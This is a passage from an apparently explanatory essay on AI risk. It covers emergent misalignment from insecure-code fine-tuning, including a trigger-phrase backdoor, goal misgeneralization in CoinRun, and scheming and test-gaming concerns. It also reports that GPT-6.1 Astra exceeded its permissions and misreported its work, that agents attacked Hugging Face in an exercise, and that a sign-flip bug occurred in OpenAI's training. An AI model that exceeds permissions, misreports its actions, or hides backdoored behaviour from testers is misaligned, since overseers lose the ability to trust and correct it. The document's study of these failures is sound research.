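Later experiments found a larger role for gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew weights at random until a network fitted its training data. Widening the networks improved those trained with SGD but made little difference to the random ones, so SGD must add a preference of its own. Extra depth harmed both kinds. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, a much simpler problem that theorists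 often use as a stand-in for neural networks. They proved that random drawing generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases. Volume doesn't fully explain generalisation in either study, and their findings on depth conflict.

Drawing weight settings at random quickly becomes impractical. With ten image categories, blind guesses would get 30 images right once in 10^30 attempts and 600 images right once in 10^600. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got further with a method from physics called the Wang–Landau algorithm. It moves through the possible settings by changing a few weights at a time, favouring combinations of training and test accuracy that seem rare. It estimates how many settings produce each combination from how strongly it has to favour that combination to visit all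 of them equally often.

Pakman and his co-authors used networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. These are the results for their basic network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The "random" column gives the most common test accuracy among all weight settings that classify every training image correctly.

| Images | Number in training | Random | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
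|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

With 30 images, gradient descent finds networks about twice as accurate as a typical random network that fits the same data. The accuracy gap generally shrinks as the data grow, which may explain why earlier studies with different amounts of data disagreed. There were exceptions, such as a deeper network whose gap on digits rose from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600.

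If the trend continued up to the trillions of words that language models train on, the volume of settings might be a good guide to what training produces. But this extrapolates very far from 600 small pictures, and Pakman and colleagues say they aren't trying to model modern large-scale training.

### The odds of drawing a language model

Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, one of the critics who wrote the parody about addition, have made a similar estimate for an actual language model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, chose Pythia 31M, a very small model with about 31 million weights. They put the chance of getting a network that behaves almost exactly like it, by drawing from the random distribution that supplies its starting weights, at about

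1 in 10^360,000,000

They compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

To get this figure, Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained weights, pick a random direction, and measure how far they can move before the network's predictions become noticeably different. They repeat this in many directions to estimate the size of the surrounding region. Choosing directions purely at random typically gives an estimate that is too low by millions of orders of magnitude, because one can move much further in a few directions than in the rest, and random choices nearly always miss those few. They correct for this by choosing the promising directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how close they are to the true value.

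Ordinary training reliably produces working language models all the same, just as it produced networks that could add.

Comparing two networks that both do well in training is more informative. Scherlis and Belrose compared an ordinary network with a poisoned one, which fits its training data but was made to fail elsewhere. The poisoned network ended up in a smaller region than the ordinary one, as expected if training tends to land in larger regions. For much of training, however, its region was the larger of the two, and it became the smaller only after about 30,000 steps.

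Turner had asked critics and defenders of counting arguments to estimate how many weight settings lead to scheming. This method might eventually help to provide that estimate, and Scherlis and Belrose hope it will be useful for detecting scheming. At present it measures the region around one existing network, but a given kind of behaviour may occur in a huge number of separate regions. It also measures the settings that behave in a certain way, whereas the probability that training produces the behaviour depends on how many starting points lead to those settings. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring those starting points next.

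### Similar answers from different models

If training strongly favours certain results, models trained separately by different companies should turn out similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, or close rewordings of them. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers compared the answers using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two identical texts have a similarity score of 1, and two unrelated texts score close to 0.

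When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and they used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models gave 1,250 answers. Most described time as a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver.

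Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores lack a suitable baseline. The original study mentions that random pairs of answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different requests, such as one about a new religion and another about oxygen. Two people who answer the same question will use some of the same words. The critics therefore scored pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent scored above 0.8.

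That accounts for much of the similarity but not all of it. In one of the original experiments, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, which is two to three times as many. Schaeffer and colleagues also confirmed that most answers use the river, which appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers that they collected from 15 newer models and in 90.2 per cent of 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study. They dispute only that the remaining answers form a second group, since weaving appeared in just 3.3 per cent of the original answers.

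We don't know how often people would choose the river. The comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, so the models may be copying a human habit. Schaeffer and his co-authors tried to collect human answers online, but gave up on using the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Telling the models to write like a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase. A model's default answer is therefore a poor guide to the range of answers it can give, and two models with the same default may differ in their other answers.

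### Similar answers and similar minds

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, and even on images and text, are converging on the same internal picture of the world. A network represents each input internally as a list of numbers, so researchers can compare two networks by checking which inputs each one places close together. If a vision model places a photograph of a beach near photographs of harbours, a language model may place the beach photograph's caption near the captions of the harbour photographs. The paper reports that the better language models were at predicting text, the more closely their groupings matched those of vision models.

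The agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they left open whether that should count as strong agreement with some noise or as weak agreement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, then showed that common measures of similarity tend to rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have no real similarity. They corrected for this by shuffling the inputs to find the score that would arise by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the inputs disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours survived. Different networks do seem to learn some of the same facts about which things are similar, but that is much less than having the same picture of the world.

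Two networks can also produce the same output in very different ways, which the output alone doesn't reveal. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw a skull by calculating the colour at each point. Visitors to a website bred the first over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked. The researchers trained the second to draw the same skull using gradient descent. The pictures were almost identical, but changing a single weight in the first network could open and close the skull's mouth, whereas similar changes to the second mostly distorted the picture.

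Similar outputs don't show that two systems have similar minds, although they are some evidence of it when the systems also had similar data and training. Similar internal representations of the world wouldn't show it either. Two chess players may understand a position in the same way while each wants the other to lose. Representations of the world are mostly knowledge, and the arguments about dangerous AI are mostly about what a system does with its knowledge.

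In these results, models from different companies resemble one another more than separate draws from a large space of possible minds would. This supports the earlier point that different builders' faults are not independent.

### Learning to run right

The experiments so far show that training reaches only part of the space of possible networks. They provide less evidence about whether it ends up where the developers wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known case in which it didn't. The researchers trained an AI to play CoinRun, a simple video game where a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right, and only collecting it earned reward.

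When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end of the level. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it had learned to go right instead of to get the coin. The two were indistinguishable in training, just as the nine-setting network's behaviours were indistinguishable on an input of 0. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in a small percentage of the training levels, the AI missed it much less often.

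A random draw from all possible goals would almost never produce "go right". The AI learned it because going right had always led to the coin in training. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that an AI's goal could be almost anything, and against the idea that it will be the one the developers intended.

### Insecure code

Language models can go wrong in a less predictable way. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 examples of programming help. Fine-tuning means training a finished network a little further on a small set of examples. In each example, a user asked for code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or AI.

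The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, expressed admiration for Nazis, or suggested something dangerous to a bored user. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to people or harmful in ways its developers would not want. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

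The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user said he needed insecure code for a computer security class. This model didn't become malicious. The code was identical, but here the assistant was innocently helping a teacher instead of secretly sabotaging a customer's program. The damage to the first model must therefore have come from what the behaviour implied about the assistant.

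In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when the request contained a certain trigger phrase. It also gave misaligned answers to other questions when the phrase was present, but seemed normal when it wasn't. Someone who tested it without knowing the phrase could have judged it safe to release.

The 20 per cent figure comes from questions the researchers had chosen because they brought out striking answers, and the rate was lower on a broader set. Even on the chosen questions, most answers were harmless. Unlike Carlsmith's schemer, the model made no attempt to hide its views. But the 6,000 examples changed GPT-4o's behaviour in areas they didn't cover, even though they were a tiny amount of data compared with what it had already learned from.

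### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, investigated why the model learned something much broader than "write insecure code". They fine-tuned models on harmful examples from one field, such as bad medical advice, and added a penalty for changes in the model's behaviour in other fields. A model trained this way could learn to give bad medical advice and remain well behaved otherwise. Training reached this narrow solution only with the penalty.

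For a weight change of a given size, the broad solution reduced the training error more than the narrow one did, and random changes to the weights damaged it less. Solutions that tolerate such disturbance take up more volume in weight space, so ordinary training found the broad one for much the same reason that it finds simple functions in smaller networks. For a network trained on human writing, behaving badly in general seems to be simpler than behaving badly only about medicine.

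This fits the persona selection model that Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic proposed, in which training selects a character from the many that a network has learned to imitate. A person who quietly puts security flaws into a customer's program might be careless, but one who does it thousands of times is more likely to be malicious, and a malicious person will probably also say malicious things about other subjects. In the classroom version, the same code fits a helpful character, so training on it should not make a malicious one more likely.

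Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence for this inside the networks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a pattern of internal activity that is strong when the network processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened the pattern. When the researchers increased it in a normal model, the model misbehaved, and when they suppressed it in a misaligned one, the model behaved better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

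That recovery suggests the bias towards broad characters can help developers as well as hurt them. If the network can easily adopt a good character, a small amount of good training may improve its conduct in many areas at once. Such training would help less against a schemer, because a schemer already behaves well in training and leaves nothing to correct.

### What the training text contains about AI

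A model's stock of characters comes from its pretraining text, so changing that text should change which characters are easy to reach. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They gave some models extra documents in which AIs behave badly and gave others extra documents in which AIs behave well. They then presented the models with situations in which an AI could choose either a well-behaved or a misaligned action.

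A model trained without extra documents chose the misaligned option about 45 per cent of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced this to 9 per cent, while adding documents about badly behaved ones increased it. Post-training reduced the differences but didn't remove them. People who write about hostile AI may therefore make it slightly more likely, although the experiment also suggests that developers can outweigh their influence by adding other text.

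A model that picks the better of two descriptions of an action may not act that way, just as many people answer ethical questions better than they behave. A network of 6.9 billion weights is also small by current standards. Still, the result is more direct evidence about design choices than any count of minds could be, because the researchers changed one choice and measured the effect on the share of bad outcomes.

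### GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can also decline to release a model they have made. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking with anyone, and that in some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done. It also behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

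Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The model also tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. These changes may be connected, since an AI that has learned to finish difficult tasks no matter what may treat a lack of permission as another obstacle to get around. Jain mentioned a trade-off in safety work but did not give this explanation, and OpenAI has not published enough detail to confirm it.

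The company wanted a persistent assistant that stays within its instructions and reports honestly on its work. The model was persistent but fell short on the rest. This is the same general kind of failure as the CoinRun agent, and it happened to one of the best-funded developers in the world. Testing caught the fault before the public could use the model, and the company gave up a planned product launch because of it.

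One success doesn't tell us how often such tests fail. To estimate that, we would need to know how many models with similar faults had passed, and developers have probably not noticed those faults. The next round of testing may also be less informative. OpenAI intends to give the same underlying model more reinforcement learning for use in later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. If the company trains the model against the faults it found and then repeats the same tests, a pass could mean that the model has become more honest or just better at passing them.

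A decision about release also comes too late to prevent harm during development. Earlier in the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity exercise, when no customer was using the agents. For systems that can act on the internet, the chance of building a dangerous mind may matter almost as much as the chance of releasing one.

### More capable systems

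Most of these findings come from systems far weaker than the ones people worry about, and even the experiment on insecure code used a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Whether a result also holds for more capable systems depends on what caused it.

The preference for simple functions probably carries over to more capable networks. It appears in networks of very different sizes and designs, and the theory behind it doesn't depend on a network being small. But what counts as simple will change as networks learn more. "Be malicious" is a short instruction only for a network that already has a concept of malice. A more capable AI will have concepts that no current model has, and some goals that are now hard to represent may become easy. The experiments therefore support the claim that training will strongly favour a small part of mindspace, but they don't show which part.

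Models should continue to resemble each other only as long as companies use similar text and methods, and we could not predict a change from the similarity scores.

The findings about characters are harder to extend because they come from models that learned mostly from human writing. Marks and his colleagues expect human-like characters to explain less as reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks takes up more of training. A more capable model might also go wrong less openly. Betley and his co-authors could measure the effect of training on insecure code because their model said appalling things in answer to a simple question. If a more capable model changed in the same way but understood that people were testing it, it might give no such answers.

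Soligo and her co-authors mention a survey, carried out before the results on insecure code were public, in which experts failed to predict them. This failure with current systems is a reason to distrust confident forecasts about much more capable AIs, whether hopeful or grim. Repeating the experiments on each new generation of models would show whether the effects grow or shrink with capability. A steady trend over several generations would be much better evidence about the next one than any single result, though the trend could still break if a model learned to recognise the experiment.

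## Near misses and deliberate targets

Very few possible minds would want to torture anyone. In a 2012 LessWrong thread that MinibearRex started, a commenter named Shmi took this as a reason not to worry that an AI might simulate people in order to torture them. Shmi wrote that torture as humans understand it is a tiny speck among possible programs, and asked why anyone would single it out without estimating how common it is. Another user, wedrifid, replied that the odds of getting a torturing AI are almost entirely unrelated to that share, because nobody would get one by random selection. Someone would either choose it deliberately or make a comparatively tiny error while aiming for a friendly AI.

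This also answers Shmi's question about why we should single out torture. Builders aim at things people care about, so outcomes that people love or dread are much closer to their targets than most of mindspace is. We can't tell from this reply how often anyone will take either route, and we need to estimate the two separately because they have different causes.

### A minus sign away

Suppose that builders give an AI a function, V, that scores every outcome by how good it is for people. They want the AI to steer towards the outcome with the highest V. Because V scores every outcome, it ranks the bad ones as well as the good ones. An AI that steers towards the highest value of −V therefore uses the same function to find the worst outcome for people, and its program may differ from the intended one by a single symbol.

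If we reverse the goal of an AI designed only to maximise the number of paper clips, it tries to minimise that number. It may kill people in either case, but neither goal gives it a reason to keep them alive and make them suffer.

V and −V are close when programs are weighted by length. If a program that maximises V is a billion bits long, one that maximises −V might be ten bits longer. That would make it only about a thousand times less probable, although a random draw would practically never produce either.

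Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering on his website Reducing Suffering, uses the term "near miss" for an AI that is almost but not quite right. He compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0 or 100 per cent and the most revenue somewhere in between. If nobody tries to give AI human values, the risk is roughly zero, because the AI will be indifferent to people. If builders succeed perfectly, the risk is zero again. Between these extremes, the risk rises to a peak and then falls, so getting better at giving AI human values could make the worst outcomes more likely if we have not yet reached the peak.

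An indifferent AI may still know what people fear, since it can read about it, but it has no goal that ranks outcomes by those fears. The risk comes from connecting detailed knowledge of human values to the system's goals, which builders also have to do to get a good result.

### OpenAI's sign error

Something like this reversal has happened on a small scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how they trained GPT-2 at OpenAI to continue passages from books in a certain style, such as a cheerful one. Paid labellers saw four continuations at a time and picked the best. A second network, called a reward model, learned from these choices to predict which text people would prefer, and reinforcement learning then pushed GPT-2 towards text with a high predicted rating. To keep the writing natural, the researchers subtracted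 a penalty that grew as GPT-2's word probabilities drifted away from their original values:

total reward = rating − β × drift

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally produce incoherent text, since a model with the whole formula reversed would earn reward for drifting as well as for low ratings. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The paper doesn't write out the faulty formula, but its description fits two reversals that cancelled each other in the second term:

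total reward = −rating − β × drift

GPT-2 therefore kept writing natural language but was trained to get the lowest possible ratings. The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested adopting a version of the Andon cord, which lets workers in Toyota's factories stop the production line, so that any labeller could halt a training run that was going wrong.

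The instruction against explicit text seems to have determined what the reversed model wrote. Without it, the model might have produced nothing worse than gloomy stories. One mistake caused both flips, so estimating the probability of each separately and multiplying the two would have greatly underestimated the chance of both happening.

Ziegler and his co-authors called the result "maximally bad output". A commenter in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of the incident, objected that it was nowhere near maximally bad. By any ordinary standard the commenter is right, since the output was only the text that a crude reward model rated lowest. Still, the bug reversed the system's objective without destroying its ability to write, which might have seemed the most far-fetched part of the near-miss argument.

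### One in a million

An invented comparison shows why a region's share of mindspace matters so little here. Suppose that the terrible region has a share of 10^-30 under some weighting, so a random draw hits it once in 10^30 attempts. Now suppose that builders aim at human values, that one project in 10,000 makes an error that reverses the result, and that such an error escapes notice one time in 100:

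1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Hitting the region through an unnoticed error is 10^24 times more likely than hitting it at random. If the region's share were 10^-300 instead, a random hit would be far less likely, but the chance of an unnoticed error would still be one in a million. Better checks would lower that risk to one in ten million if they let only one error in 1,000 escape notice.

The figure is for a single project. Across a thousand independent projects, the chance of at least one such failure would be about one in a thousand. The figure also assumes that the checks catch this error as often as they catch others. Suppose the reversed score also feeds the display that engineers watch, so they see steady improvement while the system gets worse. If such an error escapes notice half the time, the risk per project is one in 20,000.

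Participants in the discussion of the OpenAI bug guessed at the odds of a similar error causing a catastrophe. One put the chance below one in a million that an untrained AI, given the reverse of its intended objective, would kill everyone before people noticed anything wrong, and declined to go lower mainly because they distrusted very small probabilities in general. Another started at around one in 3,000 for a catastrophe of this kind and lowered that tenfold after hearing the objections. A third defended one in a million, arguing that the bug had already happened once at a major AI company and that extra care in future would make it only about ten times less likely.

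### Whether anyone would notice

The commenter with the lowest estimate had a good reason to expect people to catch a flipped sign. A system trained on a reversed objective from the start will usually fail to learn anything. If it does learn, it will misbehave while it is still too weak to stop people from switching it off. When someone asked whether it might pretend to be friendly until its release, another participant answered that the skills needed for deception take time to train, and by then the error would be obvious.

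This reasoning is convincing for an AI that starts with no knowledge, but developers now begin post-training with a network that has already learned a lot. GPT-2 could write before the faulty training began, so its output stayed fluent. The commenter granted that such a bug seems possible if people insert an explicit goal into a system that is already very capable, but doubted that anyone will build AI that way. Post-training lies somewhere between the two cases. If a company accidentally reversed a chatbot's post-training, it would probably notice in the first few conversations. A reversal that affected only rare situations would be harder to spot.

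Another participant pointed out that a flipped sign leads to the worst outcome only if nearly everything else is right. The AI needs an accurate description of what people value and the ability to act on it effectively. If the description is poor, its reverse is poor too, and the AI may just use people as raw material. These requirements greatly lower the chance of the worst outcome while builders are still bad at specifying human values, but they offer less protection as builders improve.

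A reward model's preferences can also reverse without a sign error in the code. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area reversed its preferences in seven areas the data didn't cover. The effect resembles emergent misalignment, but the reversal was more complete than when the researchers used the same data to fine-tune the language model that the reward model was built from. Inside the network, fine-tuning first reduced the separation between sound and harmful answers, whatever the data contained. Harmful data then moved the harmful answers to the side that gets a positive score.

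Developers use reward models to train most modern language models, so a reversed one could train a language model to produce the outputs it scores highly. But the researchers chose the harmful data deliberately, so we can't infer from the result how often a developer would collect such data by accident.

Individual mistakes in such data are very common. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call flipped preferences "ubiquitous" in human feedback and propose a training method that allows for them. *RLTHF* (2025) reports reversing the human label wherever a reward model disagreed with it, which changed 25 per cent of the labels in one public dataset and 20 per cent in another. Language models trained on the revised datasets did better. Many of the original labels were therefore probably wrong, although some of the reversals may have been mistakes too.

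Scattered mistakes don't reverse what a system learns overall. Suppose that 95 per cent of people prefer an honest answer to a dishonest one, and that a quarter of all labels get flipped at random. The share of labels that favour honesty is then

0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 72.5 per cent

If 5 per cent of the labels comparing honest and dishonest answers are wrong at random, training still favours the honest answer, as it would at any random error rate below one half. But a program that mixes up the columns for "chosen" and "rejected" answers flips every label, and only 5 per cent then favour honesty. We can therefore infer very little about the rate of complete reversals from the rate of individual labelling errors.

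Yudkowsky and Soares are less confident that noticing a fault is enough. *Will there be warning shots?* contrasts AI companies with the Federal Aviation Administration, which investigates every plane crash exhaustively and keeps fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. They write that AI companies retrain a system until its strange behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. This objection applies less to a flipped sign, which an engineer can correct completely once it is found, than to faults that come from data and have no single line of code to repair.

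### Mild misses

Most ways of getting human values slightly wrong don't reverse them. Tomasik's extreme example, SignFlip, does reverse them, but he hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would protect against a cosmic ray flipping the sign, and separate teams could specify the goal independently to guard against human mistakes. He thinks another example, MisconfiguredMinds, is perhaps slightly more realistic. In it, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. These minds would suffer far less than the victims of SignFlip, because their suffering is a side effect rather than the goal, but there could be an enormous number of them.

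Tomasik also doubts that near misses are worse than other failures overall. An AI that is nearly right might still avoid the most extreme agony, whereas one whose goal is paper clips would simulate people in unbearable pain if the computation were useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what it takes to have feelings and so create fewer beings that can suffer. He thinks SignFlip and more realistic variants of it may be bad enough to outweigh these considerations even if very unlikely, but he has no firm opinion.

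He gives a simple calculation for someone whose main aim is to reduce suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that adopts this person's values can prevent at most that millionth, but if its goal is reversed, it creates all the suffering it can. On this calculation, trying to give the AI those values does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. The result is different for someone who wants more happiness. Happiness is also rare compared with what is possible, so a reversal would destroy only the little that would otherwise exist, while success would create a vast amount.

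Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that concern about suffering is harmful. The threshold depends entirely on his assumption about the default future. If that future contained a thousandth of the possible suffering, the chance of a reversal would have to exceed one in a thousand. Still, the calculation shows why people with different values might disagree about how closely to aim at human values, even if they agreed on every probability.

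### Keeping a design away from the worst

Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* proposes that builders should keep an AI's design far from any that would be a hyperexistential risk, meaning an AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paper clips. An AI with an exact representation of V breaks this rule, because its design is so close to one that pursues −V.

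The entry first considers adding a decoy term, W, to the AI's goal, so that the worst possible event is the appearance of a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code written on it. If the sign of the goal flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these papers, which would be no worse than filling it with paper clips. But an intelligent AI would see that such papers were likely to appear only because its own goal mentioned them. It would have a reason to remove W from any successor it built, which would leave the rest of the goal, V, without a decoy. Builders might avoid this by choosing an event that nobody cares about but that would happen anyway. They would have to give it a low enough weight that the AI didn't spend all its effort preventing it.

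Arbital recommends leaving the complete description of human values out of an early AI. Such an AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators had not approved. People labeling examples for it could use the same label, "bad", for death and anything worse. Reversing its goal might then lead it to kill everyone, but the goal would not contain the information needed to find a worse outcome.

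Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that could destroy it, just as a calculator that answers 34 is close to one that answers −34. Builders can't avoid this closeness, so they can only try to prevent the errors that lead from one to the other. Outcomes worse than death are a much smaller target, so builders may be able to stay well away from them.

One reader objected that an AI designed this way would be indifferent if it had to choose between causing a catastrophe and causing something even worse. It would also refuse to help a severely ill person who begged to die. Another reader asked how an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate, since to value something is to prefer it to something else. This second problem looks harder now that developers train language models on text full of human fears, but they can still apply the proposal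 to the reward. If OpenAI's labellers had given gloomy and explicit text the same low rating, the reversed reward would have pushed the model less strongly toward explicit text.

### Minds that someone builds to do harm

Someone who wants a cruel AI can build one deliberately, using the same methods as everyone else. The experiments on insecure code and on reward models suggest that a small amount of data can be enough to change a capable model's behaviour. Such a mind is therefore much easier to make than its rarity in mindspace implies. Whether anyone builds one depends mostly on who controls powerful AI and what they want.

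Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that people with strong tendencies towards manipulation, narcissism, psychopathy or sadism often gain power and may be more common among leaders than in the general population. Their main historical examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao, whose cruelty went beyond what was useful to them. According to Albert Speer, Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the executions of men who had tried to assassinate him in 1944. A dictator with similar tastes and control of advanced AI could cause suffering on a scale never possible before, and there might be nobody left to stop him.

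Althaus and Baumann say that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader dangers, such as great-power war and permanent totalitarian rule, is fairly weak. Historians may look harder for cruel traits in leaders who did great harm, and ideology or political instability may explain more than personality does. The most dangerous people are also good at hiding their character, and can lie in interviews and on questionnaires. Developers face a similar difficulty in detecting scheming AIs.

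A person or an AI that doesn't enjoy suffering may still threaten to cause it. Arbital notes that the most effective threat against an AI that cares about V is to bring about the lowest possible V. This could make such outcomes more likely even if the AI's own goal has the right sign. An indifferent AI could make the threat because it only needs to know what its victim fears. Althaus and Baumann worry that AIs might inherit a malevolent person's willingness to make threats and carry them out. An AI trained for war or extortion could acquire a similar willingness because its developers reward such behavior, though they would normally want limited harm to particular people.

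Making AI more obedient may increase the risk of deliberate misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which an AI that doesn't share human goals may try to take power, while one that reliably serves human goals could help people cause a catastrophe. As with near misses, reducing one danger may increase another. But the remedies differ, because checking for a flipped sign won't stop an owner who wants the AI to be cruel.

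Great suffering can occur without a cruel owner or a faulty AI. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* highlights AI that escapes human control and has values that don't prioritize preventing suffering. It also argues that matching AI to society's current values could preserve and amplify the flaws in those values. An AI that learned to treat animals as most people now do would be an example, and its builders might see nothing wrong with it.

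Nobody has measured how likely any of this is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces several paths to disaster, including misuse, failures within organisations and AI that acts against its developers' intentions, but deliberately gives none of them a probability. There is no obvious way to measure how likely a sadist is to gain control of a very powerful AI. Reversed rewards should be easier to study, because developers could count the affected training runs and record how long each continued before somebody noticed.

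## Pascal's mugging and its proposed solutions

A one-in-a-million chance of a disaster can matter a great deal if the disaster is bad enough. The usual way to decide how much it matters is to calculate expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. According to expected value theory, one option is better than another exactly when its expected value is higher. If every dollar is worth the same to you, a one-in-100 chance of winning $500 is worth $5.

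Suppose a stranger promises to save 10^30 lives if you give him five dollars. You put the chance he will do it at 10^-20, which is roughly the chance of guessing 66 coin tosses in a row.

10^-20 × 10^30 = 10^10 expected lives

The five dollars could also do some good elsewhere. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) cites a 2019 estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents the death of one young child for about every $3,710 it receives. At that rate, five dollars prevents 0.00135 deaths, so by the theory, paying the stranger is more than seven trillion times better. Yet hardly anyone would pay him. Philosophers use the name "Pascal's mugging" for cases like this, in which a tiny probability of an enormous stake dictates a choice that seems absurd.

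### Two muggers

Yudkowsky introduced the case in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of powers (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with that many threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

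Yudkowsky worried about an AI that weights hypotheses by program length. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, but a few extra symbols can turn a large number into an unimaginably larger one. He grants that magic powers from outside the Matrix are extremely improbable, because specifying them would take a long program. But even if their probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has characters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give roughly 3^^^^3. A person would probably laugh at the mugger, but an AI that chose by this calculation would have nothing else in its program for recognizing that the answer was silly.

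In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun promises Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, that if Pascal hands over his wallet, he will come back tomorrow with ten times the money. Pascal puts the chance of that at perhaps one in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, Pascal lowers the probability because he doubts that the man has so much.

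The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he would use them to keep any promise he might make, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he values every extra happy day equally. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion of them:

10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can't find a mistake and gives him the wallet.

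### Wagers and insurance

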